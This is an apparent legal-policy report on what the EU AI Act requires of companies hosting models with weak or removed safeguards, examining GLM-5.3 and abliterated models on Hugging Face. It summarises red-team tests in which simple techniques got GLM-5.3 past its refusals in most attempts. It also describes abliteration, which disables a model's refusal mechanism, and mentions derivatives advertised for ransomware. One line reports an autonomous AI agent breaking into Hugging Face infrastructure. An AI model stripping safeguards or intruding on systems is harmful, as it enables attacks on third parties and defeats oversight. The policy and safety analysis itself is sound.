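# Duties of cloud providers under the EU AI Act when they host a model known to lack safety constraints

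## The question and the roles the AI Act assigns

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until 2028. Some rules cover AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot or a program that sorts CVs. Others cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the trained networks on which many such applications run.

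A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ("the Guidelines") use a working test for whether a model qualifies, which is that it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the Act's unit of training compute) and can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models, and such a model counts as one with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

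The duties for models fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission lists these duties in its published answers to common questions. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also keep technical documentation on the model and give information about it to the companies that build on it. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

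However, there is often another company between the provider and the eventual user. This company is a host if it takes a model that someone else made and stores the files for download, runs the model on its own machines and sells access, or rents out machines to run it on. The question is what a host must do once it knows that a model is unconstrained, meaning that the developer released it with weak safeguards against harmful requests or that somebody removed the safeguards later. Three duties are conceivable. The host might have to decline to carry the model or take it down. It might have to notify someone, most obviously the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. Or it might have to add its own controls, such as a filter on the model's answers or a check on who is using it.

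No article of the Act names hosts of models. Article 2 lists the parties the Act covers, including providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and mentions general-purpose models only in connection with the providers that place them on the market. A host therefore has duties under the Act only if its activities fit one of the listed roles. Other EU law also applies, above all the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs the liability and duties of hosting services in general.

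### Three kinds of hosting

A repository hosts model files that other people upload and download. The main file contains the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and it usually comes with a page describing the model. The host can delete a model, attach a warning to it, or require users to identify themselves before downloading it. The host can also read the description, where an uploader who has removed a model's safeguards may well say so. Because a downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, no questions or answers pass through the repository, and the host cannot see how the model is used. Deleting the file does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

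With a managed endpoint, the host runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Because every request and answer passes through the host's machines, the host can technically screen both, attach standing instructions to each request, or cut off a customer. It may inspect little of this traffic, since business customers commonly want a promise that nobody will read or keep their data. The host also chose the models in its catalogue, so it can hardly claim not to know which ones it offers, though it may never have tested how they respond to a dangerous request.

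A customer who rents infrastructure chooses which model to run on it, and the host may not know which model that is. The host can see the account, the bill, the processor load and the volume of data moving in and out. Contracts, and sometimes encryption, prevent it from inspecting the contents of the customer's machine. It can close the account, which also stops everything else the customer runs there, but it has no natural place to insert a filter between the model and the customer's users. The host tends to learn about the model from outside, through a complaint, a press report or a letter from the police.

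These labels apply to services, and one company may offer all of them. Its position can differ between services because the possible duties do not suit each one equally well. Any host can refuse a model it knows about, but only a managed endpoint is well placed to filter the model's answers. A duty to notify would be easy to meet for a repository whose uploader has labelled the model as uncensored, but almost meaningless for a server company that does not know what its customer is running.

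### What a safeguard is, and how a model comes to lack one

A safeguard here is anything that makes a model less likely to give harmful help when asked. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending regulation known as the Omnibus, gives a fairly concrete list. Legislators wrote it for a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, but the same kinds of measure can be used against other harms. Developers can build some safeguards into the model by cleaning the training data or training the model to refuse. Others are added around the model, such as filters on requests and answers, restrictions on use, and ways of detecting abuse and acting on complaints.

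A developer that offers a model through its own website can filter out harmful requests before the model answers them. When the developer publishes the weights, the filter is not included. Anyone who then runs the model has only the refusals it learned in training and whatever safeguards they add. On a managed endpoint, the host therefore decides whether to add safeguards outside the model, such as filters, even when the developer has been careful.

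A model can lack safety constraints from the start because its developer did little refusal training, whether for lack of money or interest or out of a belief that users should decide for themselves. Someone can also alter a model that did refuse so that it no longer does, producing what people in the field call an abliterated model. The difference matters legally. If the developer released the model without constraints, there is a provider whose conduct the AI Office can examine. If a stranger removed the safeguards, the original provider may have done everything the law required, and the stranger (a "downstream modifier") may never have become a provider. Under the European Commission's indicative test, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

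Safeguards can also be weak to different degrees. A model may refuse to discuss explosives but write malware, or refuse a request in English but comply in another language. "Knowing that a model lacks safeguards" can therefore mean anything from having read the uploader's description to having seen one bad test result. A legal duty based on such knowledge would have to specify which kind it requires.

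### The roles in Article 3

The Act's vocabulary is in Article 3. EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, lists the Act as in force, and the terms that bear on hosts are these:

| Term | Meaning | Covers AI systems? | Covers general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, Art. 3(3) | Whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free | Yes | Yes |
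| Deployer, Art. 3(4) | Whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | Yes | No |
| Importer, Art. 3(6) | A person in the EU who places on the market a system bearing the name or trademark of someone established outside it | Yes | No |
| Distributor, Art. 3(7) | Anyone else in the supply chain, apart from the provider and the importer, who makes a system available on the EU market | Yes | No |
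| Placing on the market, Art. 3(9) | The first making available on the EU market | Yes | Yes |
| Making available, Art. 3(10) | Supply for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream provider, Art. 3(68) | The provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, its own or another company's | Yes | Only as a component of the system |

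The AI Act's definitions of provider, placing on the market and making available mention both AI systems and models, while its definitions of importer and distributor mention only AI systems. This matters because a model is not a system. Under Recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one.

Suppose a laboratory in Singapore uploads the weights of a new model to a commercial repository. A German cloud company puts the model on its managed endpoint, a start-up in Lyon buys access and builds a medical chatbot, and a hospital uses the chatbot. The laboratory is the provider of the model, which it placed on the market by uploading it. The start-up is a downstream provider, and the hospital is a deployer. The repository and the cloud company both supply the model for use in the EU in the course of business, so on a natural reading of Article 3(10) both make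 it available. The Act has no name for a company that does this with a model that someone else has already placed on the market. If the cloud company had resold the start-up's finished chatbot, it would have been a distributor, with duties of its own if the chatbot counted as high-risk.

A cloud company that only runs a laboratory's model is unlikely to be a provider of that model. Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and putting a brand on the service does not meet that condition. If the company adds a chat window and offers the result under its own name, it has built an AI system and is the provider of that system, but the laboratory remains the provider of the model inside it.

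The gap probably has a historical explanation. The roles of importer and distributor come from ordinary EU product law, where goods pass from a maker through a chain of traders, and the Act applied that chain to AI systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that is kept up to date, records that the Commission proposed the law in 2021 and that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models. A lawyer for a host could answer that the legislators amended three neighbouring definitions to cover models but did not amend those of importer and distributor, which suggests a deliberate choice. The Omnibus gives that argument some support, because it amended Article 3 in 2026 to redefine "safety component" and add definitions of small and mid-sized companies, but created no role for hosts.

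Article 25(4) comes closest to covering cloud hosts. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. A managed endpoint used in a high-risk system fits this description fairly well. The Omnibus also made breaches of the paragraph by "providers and operators" punishable by fines. But Article 3(8) defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, so it is doubtful whether a company that only hosts models could be fined. The duty is also limited to cooperating with a customer that is building a high-risk system, and does not oblige a host to refuse or report a model.

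### The timetable

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

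Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A repository that has accepted uploads for a few years will hold many of these models, so even a host that wants to carry only compliant models could not yet expect full compliance from all of them.

The rules for high-risk AI systems will apply later. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, along with AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. Legislators postponed them mainly because the technical standards were late. According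 to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard under the Act appeared only in October 2026.

None of this postponed the duties for models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The delay still matters to hosts because the distributor's duties belong to the high-risk rules. The part of the Act that deals most directly with companies passing on other people's products therefore does not apply to anyone yet. The Omnibus ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026.

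### The legal weight of the Guidelines

Where the Act is silent about hosts, the European Commission's Guidelines are the closest thing to an official answer. They do not bind providers, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively and that each case needs its own assessment. But they carry more weight than their non-binding status suggests, because they set out the reading of the Act on which the Commission will base its enforcement, and the Commission alone enforces the chapter on models. A company that stays within that reading has little reason to expect a Commission fine. A court could still disagree with the Commission, and the Guidelines offer no protection under other EU laws because they do not apply to them.

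In one of the Commission's examples, actor A develops a model and uploads it to an online repository that actor C hosts, and A is the provider. This helps C, but it leaves open whether C might have duties in another capacity.

Elsewhere the Commission lists ways of placing a model on the market, including uploading it to a public hub or repository, offering it through an API or a cloud computing service, and copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. Each counts when it makes the model available in the EU for the first time. The list does not specify who the provider is when a host, rather than the developer, brings the model into the EU. The closest passage concerns a developer that has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from the distribution and use of its model. If another company builds that model into a system and sells the system in the EU, that company counts as the model's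 provider. This wording does not cover a host that serves only the model through an API, because the host has not built a system.

The Commission has committed to reviewing the Guidelines when experience, technology or court rulings require it, and it may amend or withdraw them. A revised text could cover the host that brings in an excluded model. It could not create a distributor role for models, because the Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 3. In May 2026 the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still carried only the version of 18 July 2025.

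The Omnibus has since made parts of that version outdated. The Guidelines still mention the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU, which the Omnibus abolished. That power would have mattered for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for model providers to show compliance. The Guidelines also say that the AI Office supervises AI systems only where the same provider made both the system and its underlying model. The Omnibus extended that supervision to providers within the same corporate group, with some exceptions, and to systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. It did not affect the passages on repositories, APIs and cloud services.

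## GLM-5.3: is it unlawful to publish a model with weak safeguards?

GLM-5.3 is a large language model from Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI. Anyone can download its weights, and it can build working cyberattacks with little human help. Evidence that its safeguards are easy to get around has been public since September 2026, so a company that hosts it can hardly claim not to know. Whether the host is knowingly passing on an unlawful product or a lawful but dangerous one depends on whether the AI Act forbids a developer to publish a model in this state.

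### The release

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. SemiAnalysis recorded at the time that customers could use it only on Z.ai's own machines, through its API, its GLM Coding Plan subscription and a product called ZCode. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its controls before publishing the weights. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

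The capability was at least partly intended. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks specifically to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. On its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai describes the capability as "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text.

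Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection. In a news report on the launch, Baptista and Chen list screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. According to Axios, Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai defended publication by arguing that advanced cyber-defence tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams, not only the customers of a few closed-model companies. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's guardrails were temporary.

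### The September assessments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to trusted defenders. *Open weights, no brakes*, by the blogger Vonk (2026), gives figures from both assessments, mostly about exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to make it do what an attacker wants.

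| Test | How the tester scored it | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (Anthropic) | Complete exploits for known bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, counted per attempt | 50 of 410 | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Binary exploitation, 100 tasks (Anthropic) | Full control over the execution of an open-source program | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6%; Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2: 0% |
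| ExploitBench (CAISI) | Best of three attempts per task, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| ExploitGym (CAISI) | Best of three attempts per task, with partial credit | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |

Anthropic's and CAISI's ExploitBench results differ mostly because the two scored the test differently. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so 50 successes in 410 attempts came to 12%. CAISI gave credit for partial progress, as did Z.ai, whose model card reports 54.4%, not far from CAISI's figure. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model from the spring, while CAISI compared it with the best American model, so GLM-5.3 can be close to the first and far behind the second.

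Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model in isolated environments. One of them had it examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising. GLM-5.3 found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. Vonk also describes a session in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, built a working attack from a known Chrome bug. The session took 20 minutes of a person's time and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

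Other testers broadly agree about GLM-5.3's capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, also ranks it first among open-weight models. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

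The evidence on safeguards is more limited. GLM-5.3 refuses when someone asks it outright to attack a critical system, and in Anthropic's tests the unmodified model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues tried three simple ways around the refusals in a simulated world, 50 times per variant. GLM-5.3 complied in 64% of attempts with a technique that needs only ordinary access to the model, in 92% with one that depends on an option the model's operator can switch off, and in 100% when the team used a copy whose weights they had altered. Vonk reports that modified versions were online within days of the release.

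Anthropic reports that the same attacks did not succeed against its own safeguarded models. By Vonk's account, however, only the technique behind the 64% figure could be tried on Claude, because another needs an option that Anthropic's API does not offer and the third needs the model's weights, which nobody outside the company has. For those two techniques, the comparison reflects differences in access rather than how well each company trained its model to refuse.

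Anthropic is also a competitor. It sells access to closed models, to which GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative, and it ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. CAISI, which has no such commercial interest, supports the claims about capability, but the bypass rates come from Anthropic's own test. The nearest independent evidence is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which describes the predecessor's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 as "without meaningful safeguards" seems harsher than its own figures for direct requests justify. But a 64% bypass rate is high for a model that can write browser exploits, and a host would be unwise to dismiss it just because Anthropic measured it.

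### What the AI Act asks of Z.ai

Z.ai developed GLM-5.3 and published it under its own name, so it is the provider. It gets no transitional period, because the model came out after 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers had also begun twelve days before the launch. What Z.ai owes depends on the licence and on whether the model counts as one with systemic risk:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
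|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model, Art. 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data, Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it, Art. 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, Art. 55 | No | No | Yes |

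Article 53 does not require a model to refuse any request. The closest provision is in Annex XI, which requires the technical documentation to include the provider's acceptable use policies. A provider therefore has to record what it allows people to do with the model, but Article 53 does not oblige it to make the model behave accordingly. A developer could publish an ordinary model with no refusal training, hand over complete paperwork and comply fully with the article.

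The open-source exemption also removes some of the paperwork. To qualify under Article 53(2), the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported at the launch that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3 under an open-source licence. Z.ai used the MIT licence for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash. That licence lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice, without restricting purpose or territory.

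GLM-5.3 may have different terms from those two releases. If it carries the same licence, it meets the licensing condition and Z.ai has not excluded the EU. Some developers do exclude the EU. The Chinese company Tencent, for instance, has published Hunyuan models under a licence that does not apply there. Z.ai would lose the exemption if GLM-5.3's licence allowed only research or non-commercial use.

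Z.ai sells access to GLM-5.3, which raises a smaller doubt about the open-source exemption. Under Recital 103 of the Act, components that a company offers for a price or otherwise monetises don't qualify. But anyone can download the GLM-5.3 weights without paying, so the exemption probably still applies. If it doesn't, Z.ai must provide documentation and appoint an EU representative, but it still doesn't have to add safeguards.

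### Estimating the training compute

Only Article 55 requires a provider to assess risks and reduce them, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that status above 10^25 FLOP. The model card gives no figure for GLM-5.3, so an outsider has to estimate one. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token in training, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change, which is where the 6 comes from. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 40 billion of them for any one token.

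Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. If that base goes back to the one in the company's technical report on GLM-5, from earlier in 2026, the training data came to 28.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about two thirds of the threshold, but most of what the estimate leaves out would raise it. Recital 111 counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The Guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Post-training for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would therefore count towards the total if both descend from the GLM-5 training run.

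Reaching 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and then learns from the attempts that went well or badly. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six, so at 40 billion active parameters Z.ai would have had to generate and train on roughly 10 trillion tokens, more than a third of the original training data. That would be a very large effort, but it is hard to rule out for a model whose gains over its predecessor all came from post-training. SiliconANGLE reports that some of the exercises took days to complete. The formula also leaves out some of the computation needed to process very long inputs, and including it would narrow the gap a little.

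GLM-5.3 is therefore more likely below the threshold than above it, but no one outside Z.ai can be confident of this. If it did meet the threshold, Article 52 gave Z.ai two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model met the threshold or when the company learned that it would. Z.ai could have argued in the notification that the model does not pose systemic risks despite its compute.

### Designation below the threshold

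The Commission does not have to wait for 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(1)(b) it can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII tells it what to consider:

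- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

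GLM-5.3 scores highly on several of these criteria. It is very large, works on long tasks without supervision, and leads the open-weight models on cyber tests. Its reach is harder to judge because the Act's measure suits a company with customer accounts better than one that gives its weights away. The model's page on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, showed 410,074 downloads in a month, but downloads can't be counted as registered users. Automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly, and a single company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people.

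The best argument against designation is that GLM-5.3 does not match the most advanced models. CAISI estimates that it is four months behind them, and Barry estimates six to seven months. On a strict reading, a model that is behind the most advanced ones lacks high-impact capabilities, however dangerous it would have seemed a year earlier.

That reading has an odd result, since the compute presumption covers any model above 10^25 FLOP, including some from 2023 that GLM-5.3 would easily outperform. Article 51(1)(b) also refers to capabilities *or* impact. A model slightly behind the frontier that anyone can download and that often complies when pushed might do more damage than a more capable one behind registration and filters. Recital 110 lists offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks. The Commission would have a respectable case based on impact, although nobody has tested that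 argument in court.

The Annex XIII criteria measure how capable a model is and how widely it spreads, not how strong its safeguards are. A small model that answers every harmful request would therefore not qualify as a model with systemic risk, however reckless its release. Safeguards could matter only indirectly, as part of an argument about impact.

There is no public sign that the Commission has designated GLM-5.3 as a model with systemic risk or that Z.ai has notified the Commission about it. Z.ai could have done so without announcing it, but a designation would more likely be public, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Z.ai does not appear to have signed the Code either, though signing is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

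### If Article 55 applied

If the Commission designated GLM-5.3 as a model with systemic risk, Z.ai would have to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. Z.ai would also lose any benefit it had from the open-source exemption. But Article 55 does not require specific safeguards or set a limit on how often they can be bypassed, so compliance would depend on whether Z.ai's evaluation and mitigation were adequate.

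Z.ai could point to its two weeks of testing, its vetted partners, its refusal training and the benefit for defenders, which Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. The AI Office could answer that Z.ai knowingly released the model in a form that its screening and monitoring would not cover. The remaining safeguard, refusal training, failed in at least 64% of attempts with each of three simple techniques. The AI Office's argument seems stronger for a model that can build browser exploits. Yet if refusal training can always be stripped from published weights, a strict view of mitigation would come close to forbidding open release of the most capable models. The Act does not state such a ban, and it contemplates open-source models with systemic risk, since Article 53(2) expressly denies them the open-source exemption.

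A release could be unlawful under other EU law even if it complies with the AI Act. Directive 2013/40/EU on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for such attacks, where the distributor intends them to be used for that purpose. The directive is unlikely to cover GLM-5.3, which is mainly a coding model and which Z.ai promotes for defence. It might apply more readily to someone who removes a model's refusals and advertises the result to criminals.

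### What a host of GLM-5.3 can know

A host that has read the September assessments knows that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, but it mostly cannot get the facts it would need to know that Z.ai broke the AI Act. The compute total is in Z.ai's records. Any technical documentation Z.ai owes goes to the authorities on request, and any notification goes to the Commission.

The host can check from outside whether the Commission's list includes the model and whether Z.ai has published a summary of its training data. A missing summary would be a breach, because even open-source providers must publish one. This is the breach a host could most easily discover, but it is unrelated to safeguards, so the host would learn little from it about whether the model is safe to host.

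Even solid proof against Z.ai would not give the host a duty under the Act, because Articles 53 to 55 bind only providers. For a company that only hosts GLM-5.3, the answers are therefore fairly simple:

- It does not have to refuse the model or take it down. A designation would add to Z.ai's duties without in itself making it unlawful for others to carry the weights.
- It does not have to notify anyone. Article 89 lets downstream providers complain to the AI Office about a breach, but that is a right, and a company that builds no AI system does not have it. The host can of course still write to the AI Office.
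- It does not have to add controls, though on a managed endpoint it has good reason to.

A cloud company that serves GLM-5.3 from its own machines has reason to add voluntary controls because Z.ai's request screening and monitoring do not apply there. The company can switch off the option that produced the 92% result and filter requests and answers to reduce the 64% figure.

Under the DSA, a host's knowledge has legal consequences only if it concerns illegal activity or illegal content. A test report with a 64% bypass rate does not show that the weights are either.

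## Hugging Face: a repository holding thousands of models with safeguards removed

Uploaders on Hugging Face often advertise that their models lack safeguards, whereas a cloud provider hosting GLM-5.3 has to rely on outside testers to learn that the model's safeguards are weak.

Hugging Face started in New York in 2016 as a chatbot developer and later turned to hosting. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) classes it as a model marketplace, a platform where users upload models that others can download, try out or build on. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted 3,030,698 public models there at the start of September 2026.

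### The catalogue

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July 2026. All three tags mean that somebody has removed the model's safeguards. The tagged models make up about 0.2% of the catalogue, but the real share of models without safeguards is probably higher, because a third of the model repositories have no description page and nobody has to label an altered model.

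In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that an uploader called Audnai had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai, which users can download after accepting some conditions. Audnai claims that this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The unmodified model refused more than 90% in Anthropic's tests, which used a different set of requests.

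Other uploaders go further in their advertising. Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 derivative whose page described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators claimed to have tested its ability to produce ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic" because open-weight models are now almost as good as the best closed ones. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure in July. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards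 themselves, but he thinks offering models without safeguards to everyone is a different matter and that somebody should raise it with Hugging Face.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, replies that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) adds that Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, and that Woodward also sees a use for these models in defensive work. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the scientific basis for abliteration, is "a bit torn" and would like to see something between full developer control and no safeguards.

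Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker's article mentions, is not complete. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced on 3 September that the chipmaker had agreed to pay about $12.9 billion. The US Justice Department has since been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December, the companies still needed regulatory clearance and hoped to close in the first half of 2027. Until the deal closes, Hugging Face makes its own decisions about its catalogue. Huang has promised that the platform will stay open to every model builder and that Nvidia will help with safety and model evaluation, which leaves the future of abliterated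 models fairly uncertain.

### What the content policy forbids

Hugging Face's content policy does not ban removing safeguards as such. In the wording preserved by ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, it restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

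Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things a moderator could consider: what the uploader intends a model for, how people have misused it, and what it could be used for. The words "designed to" refer to the uploader's intention, which a moderator can often judge from the title and description. The ban on generating malicious code is harder to apply. If it covered every model able to write such code, Hugging Face would have to remove the original GLM-5.3 and most other good coding models. If it covers only models made for that purpose, an abliterated general model may stay, but one advertised for writing ransomware should be removed.

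The October removal fits the test of intention, but leaving up the derivative whose creators advertise ransomware does not fit it well. Hugging Face may have left it up because "offensive security" is also the ordinary name for a lawful trade, in which companies pay testers to break into their own systems, though that would also have been a reason to keep the model it removed.

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* acknowledges that moderating models is difficult and argues that they need deeper analysis than static content does. Gorwa and Veale describe an early case from 2022, when a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered it. Its chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings but without its browser demo. Staff later blocked all access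 to the model.

A private policy can also have legal effects. Article 14 of the DSA requires a host to apply its own terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. Gorwa and Veale point out that such duties apply to platforms much smaller than the big social networks. The duty mainly protects uploaders from arbitrary removals. A regulator might use it to question why near-identical models get different treatment, but it would be a stretch to read it as a duty to remove all 6,500.

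### Who the provider is under the AI Act

Under the repository example in paragraph 51 of the Guidelines, the developer who uploads a model is its provider. Z.ai is therefore the provider of the original GLM-5.3, so Hugging Face does not have the duties in Articles 53 to 55 for that model.

The example is less helpful for the abliterated versions because the uploader in the example developed the model. Audnai altered a model that Z.ai had developed, and so counts as a provider only if the alteration passed the one-third compute test for downstream modifiers.

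Abliteration does not come close. The method grew out of a finding by Arditi and his colleagues in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal machinery determines whether it refuses. Somebody who locates that part can disable it without retraining the whole network. Suppose the work involved running 100 million tokens through GLM-5.3, which is a generous allowance. At two operations for each of the 40 billion active parameters, that makes:

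2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP

A third of the estimated training compute for GLM-5.3 is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 300,000 times the compute used for the abliteration in this example. The European Commission has a substitute threshold for modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute. For a model without systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, which is still about 4,000 times what the abliteration used.

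However, the compute test is only indicative. Under the principle in paragraph 62, a modifier becomes a provider when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the Commission had designated GLM-5.3 as a model with systemic risk, it could argue that removing the refusals changes that risk a great deal. That argument would be awkward to make, because the Commission puts the duties on the modifier on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the change in risk, and anyone who publishes a model's weights today can foresee that somebody will abliterate it.

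Probably nobody has AI Act duties for the altered version as a separate model. Z.ai is responsible for the original, Audnai used too little computing power to count as a provider, and Hugging Face developed neither version. Hugging Face's position would be the same even if Audnai did count as a provider.

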